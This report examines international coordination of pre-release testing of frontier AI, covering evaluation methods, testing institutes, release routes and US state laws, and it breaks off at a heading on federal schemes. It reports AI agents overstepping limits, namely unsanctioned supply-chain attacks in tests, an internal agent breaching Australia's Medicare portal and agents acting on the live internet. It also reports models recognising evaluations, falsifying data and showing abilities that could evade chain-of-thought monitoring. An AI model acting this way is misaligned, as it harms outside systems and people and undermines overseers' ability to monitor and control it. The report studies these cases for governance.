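# International coordination of pre-release testing for frontier AI

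## What pre-release testing is and who does it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Such models can write software, answer science questions and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The same abilities can help an attacker break into a network or a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. Developers, a few government institutes and some private organisations therefore evaluate the dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards of new frontier models before release, a practice called pre-release or pre-deployment testing.

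Most testers are national or private bodies, but a company in California can put a model online and have customers in most of the world within days. A government that took no part in the testing must then rely on someone else's results, repeat the work, or go without any. International coordination of pre-release testing covers the ways governments could share the task: running joint tests, accepting one another's results, using evaluators that several countries trust, and making agreements with other states, including rivals. How far governments can take any of these approaches depends on what a test consists of and how much they can rely on its result.

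### What a test measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from an association of large AI developers, describes three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed, usually automatic, scoring method, so others can rerun it on other models. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and look for flaws. A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as web search. When the tasks represent steps in a harmful project, evaluators call the trial an uplift study, because the difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps.

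Automatic tests can cover many areas in a few days, but uplift studies take too long to design and run for any tester to use them for every danger. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses a mix of methods. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the institute's cyber tests, which include 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty and simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average and completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

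A score also depends on how hard the tester tries, so a low score can reflect either a weak model or a weak test. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tuned settings, further training on similar tasks, access to tools and more computing time. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the institute had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to the most that a well-motivated attacker might get out of a model. By mid-2026, AISI had found that raising the limit on computing alone changed both the capability it measured and how fast the frontier seemed to move.

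High scores can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company built a second test from 20 flaws that became known more recently, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

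Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities. They make those capabilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses a question looks much like one that cannot answer it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it and others tested the model, gives results for 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge behind biological threats. Astra scored 63.33%, well under the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline. To deal with this problem, testers separately measure how capable the model is with its safeguards reduced or removed and how well the safeguards hold when they are on.

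Assurance is broader than evaluation. It means evidence and independent checking that justify confidence in a claim about a model or its developer, and test results are one part of it. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too young for an independent test to certify that a system is safe, and it presented its results as a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses.

### The steps of a government test

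UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before the release of 3 September 2026 is a well-documented example of how such a test runs.

The institute needs the developer's consent to get access to a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

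**Delivery.** The developer then gives the testers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, usually from late in training. The developer may keep adjusting the model and its filters until launch, so the version the institute tests can differ from the one the public gets. Tests run with the filters on mainly measure the filters. UK AISI ran Astra without its cyber classifiers, the automatic filters that block help with cyberattacks.

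The window for pre-release testing is short. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing, an ideal it was still working towards. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in capability, one to two weeks of standard testing follow, with hand-built elicitation and some expert red-teaming. The deepest tier, with full red-teaming and possibly uplift studies, takes several weeks. AISI did not yet know how reliably a clean result in the light tier predicts clean results in the deeper ones, and a false negative in the light tier would end testing before the deeper tiers began.

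In 2024, UK AISI listed four domains for testing: misuse, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society. Misuse covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Autonomy covered whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight. The institute's published contributions to the Astra system card cover the model's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it.

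The institute sends its findings to the developer, who can fix any faults. In July 2025, for example, the US body CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The CAISI team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI credits rapid feedback between the two organisations with resolving weaknesses of this kind.

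The developer decides whether to release a model. For Astra, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The institute supplied evidence for that judgement but had no vote.

### The result for GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested whether Astra would stay inside difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of the tools and the outside world, and Astra could not reach any real system. In a substantial share of runs, it went outside the exercise by carrying out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against simulated projects it had no permission to touch.

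*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports, from the institute's account of 28 September, that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The system card of 3 September gives different numbers for what appears to be the same line of testing. It reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither source explains the difference between 12% and 29.2%, and UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared. The exact rate is therefore less certain than the broader findings that Astra did this more often than the models before it and that plainer instructions sharply reduced the behaviour without ending it.

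OpenAI's own testing suggested the opposite. Using each model, the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its internal work and counted serious departures from what the user wanted. Astra had 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned. The two results are compatible because ordinary office coding is very different from a frustrating hacking exercise with an open door. A government that had seen only one result, whichever it was, would have formed the wrong general impression of Astra.

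The largest doubt about UK AISI's result is that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. In its written reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and it sometimes identified real inaccuracies in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of bounds. The institute concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

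The test cannot be used to estimate how often customers would encounter the behaviour, because UK AISI had removed filters that OpenAI designed to block it. The test also covered only a narrow range of possible misconduct. There was no agreed rate above which a model should be withheld, so neither 12% nor 29.2% was enough by itself to decide whether a model should be released.

A second set of tests concerned oversight. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers. UK AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with an estimated length of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model escape monitoring, but the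 institute did not directly test whether Astra does so. It ran out of time for the agentic tests, in which the model acts over many steps with tools, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

### Who tests, with what money and what powers

Developers do most pre-release testing. They have access to the model first, can see its raw reasoning and can use more computing power than outsiders usually can. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 hours of processor time. Developers also have the most obvious conflict of interest, which is a reason to involve outside testers.

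Several private evaluators tested Astra beside UK AISI, each in its own speciality.

| Tester | Access to GPT-6 Astra | A main result, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (government) | Cyber classifiers off, simulated environments | Unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs; Sol 6.3% |
| Apollo Research (deception and sabotage) | Three days, two of them with high-volume access | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs; Sol 36 of 100 |
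| Irregular (cyber) | Isolated environments without public internet | Solved 86 of 226 realistic attack challenges; Sol 34 |
| SecureBio (biology) | Versions with and without safeguards | Safeguarded version refused 82.9% of requests marked for refusal; Sol 66.2% |

Apollo thought the low rate of misconduct it found in Astra was not substantial evidence either way. The testing window was short, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest.

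Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its main suite as attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The firm observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff let the model work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents and recorded working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which it defines partly by the ability to attack many hardened systems without human help. An outside government with only Irregular's report might not have reached that conclusion.

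On the government side, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That month it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together covered most of the leading American developers. UK AISI tests many of the same companies' models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have their own institutes, which compare methods with the British and American ones through an international network.

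More funding does not give a government testing body more legal power. Published figures put CAISI's budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at nearly $90 million, roughly six times as much, although most of the developers concerned are based in the United States. The ratio is only a rough guide to testing capacity, because UK AISI also studies persuasion, fraud and AI at work, and neither total isolates the cost of pre-release tests. Both institutes can offer a partner country experience in testing, but UK AISI has no more authority than CAISI, since both depend on voluntary agreements. The AI Office has less experience to offer but more legal power, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, require access to a model for evaluation and fine a developer that breaks the rules.

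### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2026

The current arrangements go back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November, records a plan by ten countries and the European Union to work with ten companies on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. The countries included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. The governments recognised a role in ensuring that models developed within their borders undergo outside evaluation. They also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model would be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". The United Kingdom launched its institute at the summit and had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024. In April it signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute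 (now CAISI) to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, and a second, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December.

Since then, most new agreements have been between one government and one company. UK AISI widened its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same month that CAISI made agreements with both companies. Arrangements between governments have been looser. UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings, and the United Kingdom and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Joint testing also continued in July 2026, when CAISI and UK AISI assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese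 company Moonshot AI, and found it behind the leading closed American models. The Bletchley text foresaw that a model's home government would oversee the tests and pass the results to every country where the model would run, but this has not become the general practice, and UK AISI tests American models because the companies that make them allow it.

### Models and developers, release and internal use

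A model test shows how one checkpoint behaves under stated conditions. An audit of a developer checks whether the company does what it claims, including whether it protects the model's files from theft, whether its monitoring works, whether staff can stop a dangerous run, and whether it follows its own safety policy. The Astra system card describes encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of all internal work in which the model uses tools, and people on call who can halt it. Prompting the model could not confirm any of these measures. OpenAI's full safeguards report is also internal, and the public has only a summary. Some of UK AISI's newer work is closer to auditing. In July 2026, AISI described a team that tries to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, which tests the developer's controls more than a model.

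The other distinction is timing. A model is released when people outside the developer can use it, but staff and automated research systems may have been running it for some time before then. Harm can reach outsiders without any release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and evaluation. It required the Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and initially restricted its deployment.

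Testers face the same hazard. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs of one of its own cyber challenges and found that in 10 of them, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Giving a model with reduced safeguards to more institutes in more countries would increase the number of places where this can happen, unless each institute can contain the model.

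In 2024 AISI outlined a schedule that would test a model during training, whenever it passed the previous state of the art, and again after major changes such as new tools. The Bletchley statement covered tests before and after deployment but did not mention a developer's internal use. A foreign government that receives results only at release learns about the model its citizens are about to use, but nothing about the risks the developer ran while building it.

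## How a model released in one country reaches the others

A developer can offer a new model to anyone with an internet connection, to a few chosen partners, to users in certain countries, or as a file to download. It can also keep the model for its own staff and research systems. This choice determines which governments can still act on a dangerous model and how long they have to do so.

### Release routes

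Most closed models reach the public through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The parameters stay on the developer's servers. Before the launch, only the company's home government, and perhaps the authorities of a market too large to give up, have enough hold on the company to have a say. Other governments can act only once the product is on sale, using their existing consumer, privacy or criminal law. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent to paying subscribers. It was the first product the company had rated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The following week, the Australian chapter of PauseAI, a campaign group, referred OpenAI to the federal police over concerns that the product might break Australian law, according to Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons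 risk*.

A government can order internet providers to block a service, but users can get round most blocks with a cheap virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. The developer has much more control because the model runs on the developer's own servers. It can add a filter or switch the model off for every country on the same day. After a worldwide launch, a foreign government may therefore achieve more by persuading the developer than by blocking the product.

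Some models go to selected partners first. Information Age reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only as a limited preview. The developer picks the partners, so its home government has the most influence over the list. In September 2026, CNA carried a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. Outsiders need a stolen password or a helpful employee at a partner organisation to get access, so a partner-only release is harder to get round than a block on a public website.

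A country left off the list has few users to protect, but someone with access to the model can still attack that country's networks. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies they could defend themselves without the most advanced models, and pointed them to long-neglected basic security measures. This is sensible advice about defence, but the Australian government would not learn what Mythos can do by following it.

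In a region-limited launch, the developer makes the model available to the public in some countries but not others. Google opened its Bard chatbot in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until July, while Ireland's data protection authority was asking for more information. The authorities of an excluded country have bargaining power as long as the developer wants access to their market. Users in excluded countries can often get in anyway. They can use a VPN to get around a check on their internet address, though checks on payment cards or phone numbers take more effort to evade. The larger weakness is that people inside the launch area can still use the model to harm people outside it, for example through fraud.

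A model released with open weights in one country can be used in any other. When the Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of one of its GLM models, anyone abroad can download them and run the model without further contact with Z.ai. The company cannot see who has a copy, add a filter to it or recall it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public. Users can also edit or retrain a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, though this is sometimes unnecessary. The Decoder reported that when UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block work on software exploits or offensive cyber operations.

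After a developer uploads an open model, a government can take down a download page or forbid companies on its territory to host the model, but it cannot remove copies in other countries. Only a government with authority over the developer can stop the release, and it must do so before the upload. For many of the strongest open models, that is the Chinese government, whose testing rules differ from those in the West.

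Hardware slows the spread a little. The largest models need servers that few individuals own, although hosting companies rent them out. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by the research organisation Epoch AI, models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Open weights also have advantages. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt such models to their needs and collaborate more easily. Foreign institutes can also download and examine a model without asking for access, but only once everyone else can download it too.

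### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag between a closed model and a downloadable one with similar abilities limits how long any control on the closed model can work. If the United States makes a developer filter a dangerous ability out of its product, a downloadable model with a similar ability and no filter may become available some months later. The developer and the authorities can use those months to warn people and fix vulnerable systems.

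Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, focuses on hacking ability.

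| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its tests. Epoch's later cyber figure does not show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch used different tests and a different model, and the two ranges overlap.

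The true gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight. That correction may be too large, according to the same analysis, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to protect their data, and a poorly run copy makes the model look weaker than it is. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

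A model several months behind the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the narrower gap gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

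### Use inside the developer: the Medicare portal breach

A model can also affect foreign countries while only its developer is using it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, says this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models.

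The agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held aggregate statistics, not individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters, "The AI agent found a way around those blocks" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

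| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check |
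| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 days to report it. Australian officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

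Of the routes described here, internal use gives foreign governments the fewest ways to intervene. Australia could not set conditions on a launch because there was none, and it had no local customers to warn or product to block. The US government might have demanded tests before OpenAI gave the agent access to the internet, but a test scheduled just before public release would have come too late. Cyprus Mail notes that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems, and some breaches in 2026 began with testing contractors.

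Better coordination of model testing would have fixed only part of this. The portal had a flaw, its operators did not notice the intrusion, and the warning went to an inbox that nobody read for almost 36 hours. A named contact in each government would have helped with the unread warning at little cost. Enforcing existing law might also have helped. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should first consider enforcing their existing laws against unauthorised intrusion. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that by November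 the government was planning a dedicated regulator and significant penalties.

### The case for coordination

Many governments agree that no country can handle these risks alone. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government, including those of Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a statement to that effect, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The argument for coordinating testing also depends on three claims about what happens when each country decides for itself: countries test too little, they repeat each other's work, and developers play them off against each other.

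The claim about too little testing is a standard argument about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used the idea to explain why developers need guardrails. It applies to governments too. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a worldwide loss *L*, and one country would bear a share *s* of it. A test costs *c* and lowers the probability of the loss by *p*. The world as a whole gains *p* × *L* from the test. The country that pays for it gains only

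*s* × *p* × *L*

and has a selfish reason to run the test only if this is more than *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 5%, *p* is one percentage point, *L* is $100 billion and *c* is $100 million. The world gains 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is ten times the cost of the test. The country gains 5% of that, or $50 million, so paying for the test alone would leave it $50 million worse off. A government that counted only its own citizens' losses would not run the test. If twenty such countries split the bill, each would pay $5 million for an expected gain of $50 million. Each would do better still if the other nineteen covered its share, so the arrangement needs some way to keep its members contributing.

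The result depends heavily on the cost of the test. UK AISI's whole annual budget is nearly $90 million, so $100 million is a lot for testing one model. At $10 million, the same country would come out $40 million ahead by testing alone. Even at $100 million, a country that expected to bear more than 10% of the loss would pay for the test by itself. But that country might still test less thoroughly than would be best for the world. Suppose a further round of tests costs another $100 million and lowers the probability by 0.3 percentage points. The world would gain $300 million, but a country with a 25% share would gain only $75 million, so it would not pay for that round.

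The value of *p* includes the chance that somebody acts on a bad result, so it may be close to zero for a test that a developer is free to ignore. The formula also leaves out what a government learns by testing, such as how to defend its own networks. That may be one reason the United Kingdom, a medium-sized economy, spends far more on its institute than the United States does on CAISI. A government that weighed only its share of the loss would be unlikely to spend that much.

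Still, most countries do little testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mainly Chinese experts with some from Europe and elsewhere, examined public information on 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in institutions and organisation. That fits the externality argument, but it fits equally well with a shortage of specialists or of access to models, and sharing the cost of testing would not fix either shortage.

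The second claim is that countries waste time by repeating the same work. If five authorities each test a model for four weeks, one after another, the developer waits twenty weeks. If all five start on the same day, it waits four weeks, but its staff have to support five teams at once and secure five copies of a model with reduced safeguards, or five connections to it. If one authority runs a shared four-week test and the other four then take a week to check the results, the developer waits five weeks.

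Twenty weeks is a little over four and a half months, longer than Epoch's estimate of the general lag. If open-weight developers kept to their usual pace, they could release a model with similar abilities before the fifth authority had finished testing. They might slow down, however, if they rely on studying the closed models that the tests were delaying. The twenty-week queue has not happened, and outside testers of GPT-6 Astra worked at around the same time as one another. For now, the danger of repeated testing is a forecast of what would follow if many countries made their own tests compulsory.

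The third claim, currently the weakest of the three, is that developers will launch first where the rules are lightest, which would disadvantage any country that tightened its own. Developers have an incentive to do this, because a few weeks of sales and user feedback are worth a lot in a fast-moving market, but evidence that safety testing rules have had this effect is much harder to find. A regulator's questions delayed Google's launch of Bard in Europe, but only by about two months, and the questions concerned personal data. American companies launch in the United States, where testing for dangerous capabilities is mostly voluntary, but they would have reason to launch at home under stricter rules as well. The evidence would be stronger if a developer changed the order of its launches after one country tightened its testing rules. Australia's planned regulator may provide such a case.

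### Objections to coordination

The results of a good test should be valid everywhere, because a model's ability to write an exploit is the same in every country. One capable tester might therefore be enough, provided it shares its findings in time and is good enough at every kind of evaluation. The other governments could then save their money, and fewer of the scarce people who can run the hardest evaluations would be needed. But the reported White House request to keep new models from British testers suggests that even close allies cannot count on findings being shared, and the conflicting results for Astra showed how misleading one tester's findings can be.

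That experience supports a different objection, that many independent national tests catch more faults than one coordinated test. If each tester misses a certain fault 40% of the time, five independent testers will all miss it about 1% of the time. If the five use the same method and share its blind spot, the chance stays at 40%. A coordinated system that made every institute run identical tests would lose this advantage. But separate institutes may also all miss the same fault if they buy the same benchmark, get the same few days and face a model that recognises when it is being tested. A group of countries could agree to divide the work, with one institute attacking the safeguards and another studying biology, and have a second team repeat only the results that would change a decision. That would preserve some variety without a twenty-week queue.

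Coordination may also delay useful products. Patients, programmers and researchers go without the benefits of a good model for every week it is held back, and a group of governments may move only as fast as its slowest member. In cybersecurity, delay also reduces safety, because defenders can use a strong closed model to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model gives every attacker a similar ability. If defenders have a four-month lead, a four-week test uses up nearly a quarter of it, and a twenty-week test uses up all of it. This is a good argument for a fixed time limit on shared tests and for giving defenders early access while testing continues. It is a weaker argument against coordination, because separate tests in sequence would take longer. But a shared test with more participants would probably be slower than a single voluntary test, and its supporters have to show that the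 problems it finds justify the delay.

The last objection is to pre-release testing itself. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that dangerous abilities may become apparent only once a model is in use. Its examples are old for the field, but the mechanisms still apply. Users get past safeguards in ways that testers missed. Other developers add tools that let a model do things it could not do alone, or train it further, sometimes for as little as $200, in ways that make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when important new information about a model appeared after release.

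How much this objection weakens the case for pre-release coordination depends on how the model is released. If the model runs on the developer's servers, governments could share incident reports after the launch and the developer could still change or withdraw it everywhere, so problems the first test missed are easier to fix. An open-weight model can't be recalled if a danger is discovered after release, which makes testing before the upload more valuable even though the test will miss things. The Centre for Future Generations also points out that a developer can already have a dangerous model before release, and that someone might steal it or release it by accident. It proposes regulating before development begins and exploring international cooperation on development itself.

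## What national rules require before release

A government can place four kinds of duty on a developer that is about to release a frontier model. A duty to test requires the developer or someone else to evaluate the model. A duty to publish requires the developer to tell the public what it did, even if it did very little. A duty to report requires it to send information to an authority, often in confidence. A duty to be audited requires it to let an outsider check whether it followed the law and its own safety policy. The American state laws on frontier models rely mostly on publishing, reporting and auditing. None of them specifies a test that a model must pass or requires a developer to get the state's approval before release.

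China requires a security assessment and a filing before a public launch. Among general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on those with systemic risk. Developers can also agree to follow the safety and security requirements in a code of practice under Article 56. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties since 2 August 2026. The United Kingdom still relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

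Most of the leading developers are American, so American rules largely determine what evidence exists by the time a model reaches anyone else.

### The state laws

Goodwin (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

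New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought its duties were too broad and not specific enough. In March 2026, she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois' SB 315. The Illinois bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

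The laws cover nearly the same companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure, and both laws count later fine-tuning towards the total. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model this big must still publish a basic report and notify the state of serious incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws apply to anyone whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier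 developer in the world.

New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. These laws do not cover most ordinary harms, such as fraud against individuals and biased decisions.

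A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, assesses models against them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. This is the closest the state laws come to requiring tests, and the developer largely decides which tests it must run. A developer that commits to an uplift study for every new model breaks the law if it skips one, while a competitor that commits only to automatic benchmarks has to run only those. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, but neither New York nor Illinois sets a minimum amount of outside testing.

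Each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, needs a transparency report. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, but it can meet this requirement without involving any. The report is due by the time the model is deployed, so officials may first read the results on the day customers get the model.

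New York and Illinois also have requirements that cover models not yet available outside the company. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could give a government some warning before a launch, but only about risks the developer has chosen to assess.

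A developer must notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that a "critical safety incident" has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. California allows 15 days for incident reports, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

These deadlines would probably not have helped Australia after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. The breach caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so on the published facts it would not have met the main definitions of a critical safety incident. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can qualify even if it causes no harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even a reportable incident would go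 to an American state authority first.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with its framework and publication duties, and to assess its internal controls. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may make them read these on its premises and limit their notes.

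The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and it sends the same redacted copy to the state. The private auditor will therefore often see more than the authority that enforces the law. The audit checks whether the company kept its commitments, so an auditor could complete it without running the model. The audit also does not have to coincide with a launch. If a developer published its yearly report just before releasing a new model, the next report might not appear for about 13 months.

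Neither New York nor Illinois can refuse a release because of a bad test result. Their attorneys general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. The share is even smaller for bigger companies, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

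### The federal schemes

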